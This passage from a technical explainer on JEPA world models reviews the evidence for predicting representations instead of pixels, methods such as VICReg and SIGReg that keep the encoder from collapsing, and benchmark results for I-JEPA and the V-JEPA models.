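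The predictable codes reduced pixel error in the generated videos by 3% in familiar settings, 14% on unfamiliar robot setups and 10% at the end of long rollouts. A version that instead learned to predict the next frame's pixels did little better than plain reconstruction. These results from a video generator are good evidence for the core of LeCun's argument, that a representation should be easy to predict.

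With a more predictable code, however, the autoencoder needed about 35 times as many training updates to reach the same picture quality. Scardecchia and Yang reduced this problem by also giving the decoder an earlier frame, so the code only had to represent what had changed. With equal training budgets, this method cut errors by 15–24% in unfamiliar settings and at the end of long rollouts.

One practical reason to predict pixels is that a general-purpose vision-language model can assess from a generated video whether a robot succeeded. It can't do this from the abstract numbers that a JEPA predicts. Wang and colleagues consider this lack of readable output the main drawback of the JEPA approach.

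### Predictable does not mean useful

The last step of LeCun's argument is the weakest, because a JEPA's training favours predictable information, while a planner needs information relevant to its task. The two often overlap, but a JEPA can keep predictable information that is irrelevant to the task and discard relevant information that is hard to predict.

Some predictable details are irrelevant. A static background is easy to predict because it never changes, so an encoder can lower its loss by recording it in great detail. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) reports an experiment that added a fixed pattern of visual noise to each recording of a simulated robot. LeWorldModel, the small JEPA from March 2026, then failed to learn anything about how the scene changes. LeCun's argument covers unpredictable detail, such as noise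 that flickers at random, but the noise in this experiment was predictable because it was fixed.

Moving distractions can have the same effect. *CF-JEPA* (2026) reports that LeWorldModel failed with just two irrelevant objects or signals in view, the smallest number tested. *CF-JEPA* proposes splitting the representation into a part that the robot's actions can influence and a part that they can't. The split model did not collapse in any of the tests. It still predicts representations, but predictability is no longer the only criterion for which information matters.

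Some relevant details are small or hard to predict, and a JEPA's representation can omit them. Researchers have found such omissions by training a decoder on a finished JEPA to see what its representation contains. Scardecchia and Yang collected several cases from earlier papers, including LeWorldModel's longer rollouts, which lose the orientation of a robot's gripper. Losing a background texture does no harm, but a robot will have difficulty picking up a plate if its model doesn't represent which way the gripper points.

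Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, put this trade-off into mathematical form. For each action *a*, they describe the environment by a table of how often each state follows each other state. The singular values of this table, *σ*₁(*a*) ≥ *σ*₂(*a*) ≥ …, measure the strength of the separate patterns in it. If the representation has *k* numbers, the lowest training error it can reach (apart from a constant) is

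*σ*ₖ₊₁(*a*)² + *σ*ₖ₊₂(*a*)² + …

The encoder keeps the *k* strongest patterns and loses the others, including any weak ones that matter for the task. A larger *k* loses less but needs more data to learn reliably. At the extreme, predicting the raw input loses nothing but needs the most data. The proven limit on how much worse the resulting plans can be grows in proportion to the number of steps. For plans of several steps, the proof assumes that each action has exactly one result, so it leaves out the uncertainty that motivates JEPA.

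LeCun anticipated part of this problem. In his 2022 paper, he suggests adding small networks to predict task-relevant quantities from the predicted representation, which would force the encoder to keep them. That seems sensible for a robot arm whose position engineers can measure. But someone must know beforehand which quantities will be relevant, and AMI Labs hopes to handle tasks that nobody has prepared for.

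### Experiments that compare the targets

In the original V-JEPA paper, *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) tested whether predicting representations works better than predicting pixels under similar training conditions. They trained two networks of the same design on the same two million videos, for the same number of steps and with the same parts hidden. One network predicted the hidden pixels and the other predicted representations of the hidden parts. They searched for good training settings for both. In most of the tests, they then froze the encoder and trained a small readout network on its representations.

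| Test | Accuracy after predicting pixels (%) | Accuracy after predicting representations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400: recognizing actions | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Something-Something v2: recognizing motions | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet: recognizing objects in photographs | 73.3 | 74.8 |
| Kinetics-400, with the encoder trained further | 85.4 | 85.6 |

Predicting representations did better in every comparison, but the only large gain was on Kinetics-400 with a frozen encoder. Many actions in that test can be guessed from the objects in view. Something-Something v2 depends much more on movement, which is closer to what a world model needs, and the difference there was 0.2 points. Bardes and colleagues report one figure per test without a margin of error, so 0.2 points could easily be chance. The gap on Kinetics-400 nearly disappeared once they trained the encoders further on the task. This suggests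 the pixel model had learned most of the same information in a less accessible form.

*What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (Yeom, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares models by how well their representations capture a robot's actions. Wang and colleagues cite it as showing that prediction, rather than reconstruction, makes a video model's representations relevant to action, but the paper's own conclusion is more cautious. Yeom, Kim and colleagues used a small network to infer a simulated robot's action between two consecutive frames from the representations of those frames. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average action.

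With frozen encoders, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.40 and VideoMAE, which learns by filling in missing pixels, scored 0.46. After both were trained further on robot actions for the same number of updates, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.863 and VideoMAE 0.829. An encoder trained only on still images reached about 0.16. Learning from video therefore seems to matter far more than the choice between pixels and representations. However, the models also differ in their data and design, and Yeom and colleagues write that their comparison "does not isolate the causal effect of the objective".

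Two other results from the study complicate the survey's summary. V-JEPA 2 held up much better than VideoMAE when the researchers added visual noise, scoring 0.66 against 0.11, as one would expect from LeCun's argument. But when they trained V-JEPA 2 further to predict the next representation from the current one and the action, its score fell from 0.455 to 0.326. These scores all come from four tasks, and across all 26 held-out tasks, the frozen V-JEPA 2 did no better than guessing the average.

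Planning tests favour JEPA more clearly. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) attached the same kind of predictor and planner to several frozen encoders and tested them on tasks with a simulated robot arm. With clean images, both V-JEPA models succeeded almost every time, while the encoders trained by other methods failed in most attempts. With corrupted or partly covered images, V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts and VideoMAEv2, a pixel-based model, succeeded in one. Different groups trained these encoders on different data, so the prediction target may not account for the whole gap.

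Cui and colleagues compared planning with two models that differed only in whether they predicted the observation or its representation. The task was to move a simulated point to a goal on a flat surface, and the models received the point's position and speed mixed with irrelevant and random numbers. Both models worked about equally well on short, easy tasks. With more noise and longer plans, the model that predicted representations did better, most clearly on tasks that took about 25 planning decisions. This result fits LeCun's argument, though the researchers chose how much of the input was noise.

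## How is a JEPA kept from collapsing?

Any JEPA trained only to reduce its prediction error can end up like the constant encoder in the ball example. If the encoder turns every input into the same list of numbers, *c*, and the predictor always outputs *c*, then

*D*(*P*(*E*(*x*), *z*), *E*(*y*)) = *D*(*c*, *c*) = 0

for every pair of inputs. A distance can't be negative, so no encoder can beat this one. A useful encoder will usually have a higher loss, because it has to predict something that varies.

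In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) call this complete collapse and distinguish it from dimensional collapse, in which the representations still vary but only within a small part of the available space. For example, an encoder with 256 outputs might effectively use only 20. The model would still work to some degree, so the problem is easy to miss.

The prediction loss reveals neither kind of collapse. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) therefore tests for collapse after training, by fitting a linear probe (a simple readout) to the frozen representations and measuring how many dimensions they effectively occupy. Both checks were needed because one comparison model's representations occupied too few dimensions, while another's occupied enough but the probe could recover almost nothing from them.

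### Contrastive training

The oldest remedy is to train on mismatched pairs as well as matching ones. LeCun used it himself in 1993, in a system for checking signatures. In terms of the energy *F*, a simple version of the loss is

*F*(*x*, *y*) + max(0, *h* − *F*(*x*, *y*′))

where *y* belongs with *x* and *y*′ is an input that doesn't. Training lowers the energy of the matching pair and raises that of the mismatched pair until it reaches a margin, *h*. A constant encoder gives both pairs an energy of 0, so it pays the full penalty *h* every time.

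LeCun objected in the 2022 paper that a mismatched pair raises the energy only around the point where it falls, so the number of pairs needed may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A wrong answer can be too high or too low in each dimension, which gives two combinations for one dimension and 2²⁵⁶, or more than 10⁷⁷, for 256 dimensions.

That is a worst case, and real images occupy only a tiny part of such a space. Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) credit contrastive methods with the early successes of self-supervised learning on images in *VISReg*. They list practical drawbacks: large batches, biased sampling, and the work of finding mismatched pairs that are hard enough for the model to learn from.

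### A slowly updated target

I-JEPA and the V-JEPA models do without mismatched pairs. They keep two copies of the encoder, one with weights *θ* that training adjusts directly, and one with weights *θ*′ that supplies the targets. The loss is

*D*(*P*(*E*(*x*; *θ*), *z*), sg[*E*(*y*; *θ*′)])

where sg stands for "stop gradient". Training treats the target as a fixed list of numbers, so it can't reduce the loss by making the target easier to predict. After each step, the second copy moves slightly towards the first:

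*θ*′ ← *mθ*′ + (1 − *m*)*θ*

This is an exponential moving average. If *m* is 0.99, the influence of any earlier set of weights halves about every 69 steps. The encoder is in effect learning to predict the output of a slightly older version of itself.

Collapse is still possible in principle. If both copies output *c*, the loss is 0 and further training won't change their outputs. Training usually avoids this, but nobody has fully explained why. Each step reduces the error against the current target, and then the target moves, which can increase the error again. The two updates together don't minimize any single stated loss, so engineers have no single number they can use to track training. Balestriero and LeCun note that the loss in recent JEPAs correlates poorly with the quality of the representation and may not fall steadily.

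The method also depends on several parts working together. In image models of this type, removing the predictor or the second encoder reduces accuracy to chance. Wu and colleagues trained DINO, a Meta image model that also uses a slowly updated copy, on a version of ImageNet in which some categories have very few pictures. DINO reached 5% accuracy, against at least 32% for the methods described below. They attribute DINO's difficulties to a lack of careful tuning, so the result is better evidence of its fragility than of its best performance. Researchers still use the method. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) keeps it while acknowledging that it gives no explicit control over how the representations spread out.

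### Variance and covariance terms

VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, penalizes the symptoms of collapse directly. For a batch of representations with *d* numbers each, *Radial-VCReg* (2026) gives its two penalties as

*v* = (1/*d*) × the sum over *j* of max(0, 1 − √(Var(*z*ⱼ) + *ε*))

*c* = (1/*d*) × the sum over all *i* ≠ *j* of Cov(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)²

Here *z*ⱼ is the *j*-th number in each representation and *ε* is a tiny constant. The variance penalty applies when the standard deviation of any output falls below about 1, as it does in complete collapse. The covariance penalty applies when two outputs rise and fall together, which discourages the encoder from copying one piece of information into every output. The full loss adds both penalties, each with its own weight, to the prediction error.

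*Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) points out that a positive weight on *v* doesn't by itself rule out collapse. A constant encoder has no prediction error, so its total loss is just the penalty, roughly equal to the weight on *v*. If every informative encoder has a higher total loss, the constant encoder still minimizes the loss.

Variance and covariance also describe a distribution only partly. Suppose each representation is a pair of numbers, and the second is always either equal to the first or its exact negative, with equal chance. When plotted, the points form an X. Each number can have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0, so VICReg does not penalize these representations, even though only the sign of the second number is unknown once the first is known. VICReg also takes a lot of computation for long representations, because the number of covariances grows with the square of *d*.

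*Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) compares these methods on small simulated tasks in which a point has to get through a door in a wall or through a maze.

| Method | Wall, small steps (% success) | Wall, large steps (% success) | Maze (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 49 | 59 | 50 |
| Moving-average target | 46 | 43 | 4 |
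| Variance and covariance | 55 | 89 | 54 |

The variance and covariance terms did best on all three. The comparison isn't quite even, because Destrade and colleagues trained the contrastive encoder separately from its predictor but trained the other two encoders together with theirs. The networks are also tiny, with about 3.5 million weights in all, so the moving-average target's 4% in the maze doesn't show that the method fails in large models.

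### SIGReg, step by step

*LeJEPA* replaces both penalties with a single statistical test called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization). SIGReg measures how far a batch departs from the target, an isotropic Gaussian, which is a round cloud of points with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction.

1. The encoder produces a representation *z* for each of the *N* inputs in the batch.
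2. The program draws a set of random directions, each a list of numbers *a* with length 1. Balestriero and LeCun recommend 1,024 of them, with a new set at every training step.
3. It projects every representation onto each direction, *u* = *a* · *z*. For each direction, the batch is now just *N* ordinary numbers.
4. For a range of values of *t*, it computes the average of cos(*tu*) and the average of sin(*tu*) over the batch. Together these form the empirical characteristic function, *φ̂*(*t*), a kind of fingerprint of the distribution. For a standard Gaussian, the cosine average should be e^(−*t*²/2) and the sine average 0.
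5. It adds up the squared differences, giving less weight to large values of *t*:

 *T* = *N* ∫ |*φ̂*(*t*) − e^(−*t*²/2)|² e^(−*t*²/2) d*t*

 In practice, 17 values of *t* between −5 and 5 are enough.
6. It averages *T* over all the directions to get the SIGReg penalty. The total loss is

 (1 − *λ*) × prediction error + *λ* × SIGReg

The formula in step 5 is the Epps–Pulley test, which statisticians have used since 1983. A 1936 theorem by Harald Cramér and Herman Wold justifies the projections, because it shows that two distributions are identical if their projections match in every direction. No single step can test every direction, but drawing new ones at each step covers many more over training. Balestriero and LeCun found that as few as 16 new directions per step could do better than thousands of fixed ones.

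SIGReg can detect the X-shaped distribution. When the points are projected onto one of the diagonals, half of them land exactly on 0, which essentially never happens with a Gaussian. SIGReg also needs little compute, because the amount grows in proportion to the batch size and the length of the representation.

LeJEPA needs no second encoder or stopped gradient, and its image experiments use no predictor network either. Training uses eight altered views of each picture, two large crops and six small ones, and pulls every view's representation towards the average representation of the two large crops. This is a plain joint embedding by the definitions in the previous section. Balestriero and LeCun consider a separate predictor justified only when the views contain different information, as when a robot acts between two frames.

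### Four inputs in two dimensions

A batch of four inputs is enough to illustrate the test. The example uses two fixed directions, horizontal and vertical, instead of random ones to keep the arithmetic short.

| Batch | Representations | *T*, horizontal | *T*, vertical | SIGReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed to a point | (0, 0) four times | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Collapsed to a line | (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (−1, 0) | 0.44 | 1.64 | 1.04 |
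| Spread out | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

At *t* = 1, the cosine average for a standard Gaussian is 0.607. In the collapsed batch, every projection is 0, and since cos 0 = 1, the average is 1 and the gap is 0.393. In the spread-out batch, every projection is 1 or −1, so the average is cos 1 = 0.540 and the gap is 0.066. The sine averages are 0 in both batches. Repeating this for every *t* gives the totals in the table.

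The penalties are in the right order, but the example also shows two weaknesses. Four points drawn at random from a Gaussian would score 1.06 on average, so the line scores slightly better than a typical Gaussian sample. In two dimensions, a larger batch fixes this. With 256 inputs, a batch collapsed to a point scores about 105, while Gaussian samples still average 1.06.

The second weakness is that the penalty has no slope when all four points sit exactly at (0, 0). The cosine curve is flat at 0, so moving one point very slightly doesn't change the penalty. Since training follows the slope, SIGReg gives it no push to separate the points.

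### Why a Gaussian?

VICReg already encourages equal variances, so the bell shape needs its own justification. A JEPA's designers don't know which tasks its representation will serve, so Balestriero and LeCun look for the distribution that limits the errors of a simple readout on an unknown task.

For a linear probe, the random error in the fitted weights is proportional to the sum of 1/variance over all directions. If two directions each have a variance of 1, the sum is 2. If their variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the total variance is the same but the sum is about 10.5. For any representation with unequal variances, there is also some task on which the inequality increases the probe's systematic error. The variances should therefore be equal, but this is not a reason to choose a Gaussian over other distributions with equal variance in every direction.

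The bell shape comes from readouts that predict by averaging nearby examples. Such an average is biased when the examples crowd to one side of the new case. The part of the squared bias that depends on the distribution *p* is proportional to its Fisher information,

*J*(*p*) = ∫ ‖∇ log *p*(*z*)‖² *p*(*z*) d*z*

which measures how steeply the density rises and falls. Among distributions with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian has the smallest *J*.

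This proof assumes that the density and the task are smooth, the readout averages over a small neighbourhood, and new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. It also assumes that the quantity to predict is equally likely to vary in any direction of the representation. This last assumption is the most doubtful, because real tasks usually depend much more on some features than on others.

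Das and Chaudhari (2026) make the same objection in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They argue that natural tasks have structure and that an uneven representation can suit them better.

The linear argument also compares representations that hold the same information, so it can't tell a designer which information to keep. (A separate theorem covers when LeJEPA recovers the true state of a system.)

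### Simpler training, similar accuracy

Balestriero and LeCun tested LeJEPA on more than 60 network architectures. In one experiment, they trained about 50 of them, from eight families, on a ten-category subset of ImageNet. Linear probes on the frozen encoders all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy. Training also remained stable in a network with 1.8 billion weights. These results are good evidence that SIGReg prevents complete collapse across a wide range of designs, whereas most earlier methods were tailored to one type of network.

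LeJEPA's best linear-probe score on the full ImageNet was 79%, with a large vision transformer (ViT-H). Wu and colleagues list 79.3% for I-JEPA with the same type of network, and 81.0% for iBOT with a smaller network. Like I-JEPA, iBOT uses a slowly updated copy of its network. LeJEPA is therefore roughly as accurate as the older methods, and its main advantage is simplicity.

An older technique, keeping a slowly averaged copy of the encoder, still helps a little. When Balestriero and LeCun added it to LeJEPA, a small vision transformer gained about three points on a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

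LeJEPA has one hyperparameter (a setting that engineers must choose), the weight *λ*, with a recommended value of 0.05. Das and Chaudhari object that accuracy on the 100-category subset varies by up to 7.7 points with *λ*, but that is over a 500-fold range, from 0.001 to 0.5. Between 0.01 and 0.1, with eight views per picture, the scores differ by less than one point. The count of one hyperparameter also leaves out the choice of views, which matters more. With four views per picture, ImageNet accuracy was 72% with two large crops and 53% with one.

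The training loss also helped predict accuracy. Across many runs with different settings, the rank correlation between the two was about 85%, where 100% would mean that ordering the models by loss ordered them perfectly by accuracy. Dividing the loss by *λ*^0.4 raised this to nearly 99%, though Balestriero and LeCun chose the exponent by looking at the accuracies. If the result holds for other kinds of data, engineers could choose between models without labels, which would be very useful for data such as jet-engine readings.

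### The galaxy comparison

The most disputed result concerns Galaxy10, a set of telescope images of ten types of galaxy. Balestriero and LeCun trained small networks from scratch on its roughly 11,000 training images, without labels, and compared them with small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which Meta had trained on enormous collections of ordinary pictures. They used the same labelled galaxies for every model in the final step.

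| Model | Images used for self-supervised training | Accuracy, encoder frozen (%) | Accuracy, whole network trained further (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA (ResNet-34) | Galaxies | 78.2 | 83.3 |
| DINOv3 (small) | Ordinary pictures | 71.4 | 81.6 |
| DINOv2 (small) | Ordinary pictures | 67.6 | 78.3 |

LeJEPA had been trained on galaxy images, unlike the models it was compared with, so the result is not a fair comparison of training methods. But an astronomer with unlabelled images does have to choose between training a small specialised model and using an existing general one, and the result suggests that training the small model can be worthwhile. LeJEPA's lead over DINOv3 shrinks to less than two points when the whole network is trained on the labels.

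The size of the rival models is a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues report 76.7% for a large DINOv2 with a frozen encoder, which would remove most of LeJEPA's lead over DINOv2, although their test conditions differ. When they trained models on the galaxy images themselves, SIGReg reached 80.5%, VICReg 79.9% and DINO 73.5%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on galaxy images with some explicit penalty against collapse, and very little from choosing SIGReg over VICReg.

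The result also does not extend to ordinary pictures. On each of five other image sets, including flowers, food and everyday objects, a large I-JEPA trained on ImageNet beat every small LeJEPA network trained on that set.

### Repairs and replacements

SIGReg spread quickly in 2026. LeWorldModel uses it, and *LeCellModel* (2026), a model of gene activity, trained less stably when VICReg replaced it. Researchers, including Balestriero, have been trying to fix SIGReg's weaknesses.

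Wu and colleagues measured how strongly each method pushes back as the representations shrink towards a point, and found that SIGReg's push fades when it is most needed. To address this flat slope, they replaced SIGReg with VISReg, which controls the size and shape of the cloud of representations separately. One term, similar to VICReg's, keeps the standard deviation of each output near 1 and continues to push hard near collapse. Another rescales the cloud and compares its sorted projections with those of a Gaussian.

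On the version of ImageNet with rare categories, VISReg scored 32.1% with its default settings, about the same as SIGReg's 32.0% and below VICReg's 33.1%. It reached 35.1% only after Wu and colleagues increased the weight on shape. This flexibility makes VISReg less simple than LeJEPA, since it has several weights to set.

Das and Chaudhari found that SIGReg can miss dimensional collapse, in which representations use only some of their available dimensions. They built batches of 256 representations with 64 numbers each, confined them to 48 dimensions, and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. Every batch passed as Gaussian, and 90% still passed when confined to 32 dimensions.

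Using more directions didn't help, and their analysis explains why. If *r* of *d* dimensions are in use, the variance of the projections differs from one direction to another by an amount that they measure as

2(*d* − *r*) / (*r*(*d* + 2))

For 48 of 64 dimensions this is about 0.010. Chance variation in a batch of *N* inputs contributes about 2/*N*, which is 0.008 for 256 inputs, so the collapse is hard to tell apart from chance. With 1,024 inputs the chance variation falls to 0.002, and the test detects the collapse. These batches were artificial, but Das and Chaudhari also found that, throughout training, real LeJEPA representations occupied far fewer dimensions than were available.

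They also argue that LeJEPA's two terms work against each other. One term pushes representations toward an isotropic Gaussian, in which a representation's length is independent of its direction. But when the views of an ambiguous picture point in different directions, training can reduce the other term, the prediction error, by shortening that picture's representation. Halving the length cuts the picture's contribution to the error to a quarter.

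Das and Chaudhari therefore propose PolarReg, which controls lengths and angles separately and lets them depend on each other. On ImageNet, it matched the final accuracy of LeJEPA and VISReg in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and ended 1.8 points higher. In a smaller experiment, an early version scored 80.0% with a term that forces length and direction to be independent and 81.0% without it. SIGReg scored 78.9%. These results are fairly direct evidence that a full isotropic Gaussian is too strict a target, at least for images.

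All penalties of this kind have a deeper limitation. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) points out that SIGReg constrains the overall distribution of representations, not the relation between a context and what follows it. That distribution can be perfectly Gaussian even when the context carries no information about the target. SIGReg also discourages the encoder from merging different outcomes, but it does not give the predictor a way to represent several at once.

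In the example of the ball on the ridge, recording only the distance from the centre solved the prediction problem. But if the ball always ends at −1 or +1, that distance is always 1, and SIGReg would penalize it as collapse. Preventing collapse can therefore limit JEPA's freedom to leave out what it can't predict. How much unpredictable detail a model keeps will depend on *λ* and on how many dimensions the designers give it to fill.

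LeCun's own collaborators haven't settled on SIGReg alone. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by LeCun and Wancong Zhang, both affiliated with AMI Labs, describes a driving model that uses a small trainable network to compress representations from a frozen DINOv3 encoder. SIGReg and a stopped gradient together keep that network from collapsing.

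## What have JEPA models learned from images, video and text?

The most thorough tests of JEPA training come from four models that Meta built between 2023 and 2026: I-JEPA for images, then V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 for video. Each is trained to predict the representation of a hidden part of the input, and a slowly updated copy of its encoder produces the target representation.

Most of the scores below come from a small readout trained on a frozen encoder. A high score shows that the representation contains the information being tested, but not that a system could use it to plan.

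### I-JEPA: filling in a picture

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA, which learns from one picture at a time:

1. The program cuts the picture into small square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels makes 256 patches of 14 by 14.
2. The target encoder, which is the slowly updated copy, processes the whole picture and produces a representation of every patch.
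3. The program picks four target blocks at random. Each covers 15–20% of the picture, and they may overlap.
4. It then picks a context block covering 85–100% of the picture and removes every patch that also lies in a target block. About a quarter of the picture's patches remain on average.
5. The main encoder processes only the remaining patches.
6. For each target block, the predictor receives the context's representation and the positions of the missing patches. It predicts a representation for each of them.
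7. Training reduces the squared differences between the predicted representations *ŝ*ⱼ and the actual ones *s*ⱼ, summed over the patches in each block and averaged over the *M* blocks:

(1/*M*) × the sum over all blocks *i* and all patches *j* in block *i* of ‖*ŝ*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ‖²

The positions play the role of *z* in the general JEPA loss. If the hidden block covers a bird's back, the predictor must infer from the rest of the bird that a back belongs there and which way it faces. Meta's researchers trained a separate decoder to turn such predictions into pictures. The object parts usually had the right pose, but fine detail and background varied between pictures decoded from the same prediction, so the prediction did not contain them.

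Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of blocks. The researchers compared several masking schemes by training a linear readout on 1% of ImageNet's labels, or about 12 pictures per category. The scheme above reached 54.2% accuracy. Hiding randomly scattered patches gave 17.6%, probably because a network can fill a small hole from its surroundings without recognizing any object. Hiding a single large block gave 20.2%.

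I-JEPA also took little compute to train. A network with about 630 million weights took less than 72 hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors. That is under a tenth of the compute needed by the same type of network trained as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in missing pixels. Each I-JEPA training step is about 7% slower than an MAE step because a second encoder produces the targets, but I-JEPA needs roughly a fifth as many steps.

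This network scored 79.3% on ImageNet with a linear readout trained on all the labels, against 77.2% for MAE. At a higher resolution, I-JEPA reached 81.1%, level with iBOT, which was among the best methods of the time that train on altered copies of each picture. I-JEPA was much worse than iBOT at distinguishing plant and animal species (47.6% against 57.3%) but better at judging distance in simple computer-generated scenes (72.4% against 62.8%). MAE did equally well at judging distance and better at counting objects, so these spatial skills don't depend on predicting representations.

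The paper also directly compares prediction targets. With 1% of the labels and a linear readout, a network that predicted representations scored 66.9%, and one that predicted pixels scored 40.7%. The gap is far larger than in the V-JEPA experiments described earlier, but it overstates the practical advantage of predicting representations. When the researchers adapted each model in the way that suited it best, I-JEPA scored 69.4% and an MAE of the same size scored 67.1%.

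### V-JEPA: from pictures to clips

V-JEPA applied the same idea to video in 2024. Bardes and colleagues assembled two million clips from three public collections: instructional videos from YouTube, the Kinetics action clips, and Something-Something v2, in which the movement matters more than the objects. Each training example has 16 frames covering about three seconds. The program cuts these frames into 1,568 pieces, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides about 90% of them.

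V-JEPA hides the same areas in every frame so that the network can't fill a gap from the frame before. The loss uses absolute differences instead of squared ones, which made training more stable. The largest encoder has 630 million weights, and training took 90,000 steps.

V-JEPA trains by filling in areas of a video that stay hidden from the first frame to the last, although its name and LeCun's talks might suggest that it forecasts the future. Bardes and colleagues also tried a forecasting version, which showed the encoder parts of only the first six frames, and accuracy on Something-Something v2 fell from 67.4% to 49.8%. Showing it parts of the first 12 frames gave 63.6%. Filling gaps therefore trained a better encoder, at least on clips this short. A planner needs a separate predictor that learns what actions do.

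The finished V-JEPA model scored 72.2% on Something-Something v2. The best earlier video model in the comparison scored 66.5%, and DINOv2, Meta's leading image model at the time, scored 50.6%. DINOv2, which had learned from a much more varied collection of pictures, was better at recognizing objects in ImageNet photographs, scoring 86.2% to V-JEPA's 77.4%.

Part of the motion score comes from training on similar videos. A smaller V-JEPA trained only on Kinetics scored 63.2% on Something-Something v2, and adding that dataset's own training clips, without their labels, raised the score to 67.4%. But 63.2% is still far above the image models' scores, so most of the advantage seems to come from learning from video.

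V-JEPA also needed fewer labels than competing models. With 5% of the Something-Something v2 labels, it scored 54.0%, while the best pixel-based model scored 41.4%. Accuracy also depended on the readout. When Bardes and colleagues averaged the representations of all the pieces in a clip, accuracy on this test was 50.1%, compared with 66.2% for a readout that learned which pieces to attend to. A very simple readout therefore misses much of the motion information in V-JEPA's representations.

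### V-JEPA 2: a million hours of video

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) kept the loss and the masking scheme but enlarged almost everything else. The training set grew to 22 million samples, including more than a million hours of video and a million images. The encoder grew to a billion weights, and training to 252,000 steps.

Training on long, high-resolution clips from the start would have taken about 60 years on a single A100 GPU. Assran and colleagues trained mostly on 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels, and used 64 frames at 384 by 384 only for the last 12,000 steps. This cut the total to roughly seven years on the same GPU.

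The larger scale modestly raised average accuracy across six recognition tests, from 84.2% to 88.2%. Eleven times as much data added 1.0 percentage points, the larger encoder added 1.5, longer training added 0.8, and longer and sharper clips added the rest.

Most of the added video came from YouTube, where the researchers selected scenes that resembled the training clips of Kinetics, Something-Something v2 and two other datasets that they later used for testing. They also oversampled Something-Something v2, whose 168 hours are about 0.01% of the total but supplied 5.6% of the training samples. They kept the test clips out of the YouTube pool, so the selection was legitimate, but V-JEPA 2's training data was less general than "a million hours of internet video" implies.

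#### Recognizing motion

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 and its rivals with the same type of readout, a small network of four transformer layers.

| Encoder | Learned from | Something-Something v2 (%) | Kinetics-400 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Pictures | 50.7 | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| SigLIP2 | Pictures with text | 49.9 | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| Perception Encoder | Pictures with text | 55.4 | 88.5 | 87.6 |
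| InternVideo2 | Video with text | 69.7 | 89.4 | 85.8 |
| V-JEPA | Video | 74.3 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video and pictures | 75.3 | 86.6 | 84.6 |

A higher-resolution version of V-JEPA 2 reached 77.3% on Something-Something v2. Both V-JEPA models clearly beat the others on tasks that depend on movement. On Kinetics and ImageNet, encoders also trained on text did better. The models were trained on different data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the JEPA loss.

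The original V-JEPA, from 2024, scores about two points higher in this table than in its own paper, apparently because the test changed. Under these shared conditions, V-JEPA 2 is only one point better than the original at recognizing motion, but nearly five points better on photographs.

#### Anticipating actions

Epic-Kitchens-100 is 100 hours of cooking video, filmed by the cooks themselves in 45 kitchens. The model receives a clip that stops one second before an action begins and must predict the action, such as washing the sink, from 3,568 combinations of verb and noun. The score, recall-at-5, is how often the right answer is among the model's top five predictions, averaged over the types of action.

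For this task, V-JEPA 2's predictor estimates the representation of the frame one second later, and a readout uses this estimate together with the encoder's output. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7%, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, PlausiVL, which uses a language model and has 8 billion weights. Even the smallest V-JEPA 2, with 300 million weights, scored 32.7%.

This was probably V-JEPA 2's most impressive recognition result. But the test covers only one type of room and a fixed list of actions, and accuracy falls when the model has to predict more than a second ahead. Epic-Kitchens was also one of the datasets that guided the selection of YouTube scenes.

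#### Answering questions about video

V-JEPA 2 can't produce words, so Assran and colleagues connected its encoder to an LLM through a small network that converts the encoder's output into inputs for the LLM. They trained the combined model on images and videos paired with text.

A controlled comparison paired a language model with different frozen vision encoders and changed nothing else. Averaged over seven tests, the version with V-JEPA 2 scored 52.3%, ahead of the Perception Encoder's 49.1% and DINOv2's 45.7%. The gains were largest on questions about the order and timing of events. This is good evidence that an encoder doesn't need to learn from text to work well with a language model, contrary to what many researchers had assumed.

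With 88.5 million training examples and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the system set records for its size on five of the seven tests and scored below Meta's PerceptionLM on the other two. On PerceptionTest, which covers memory, physics and meaning, it scored 84.0% against PerceptionLM's 82.7%. It was compared only with open models of about 8 billion weights from 2024 and 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how V-JEPA 2 compares with the much larger multimodal models of 2026.

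### Where the tasks stand in 2026

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reported 77.7% on Something-Something v2 and 40.8% on Epic-Kitchens action anticipation, gains of 0.4 and 1.1 points over V-JEPA 2. The model has about 1.8 billion weights and learned from 163 million videos and images.

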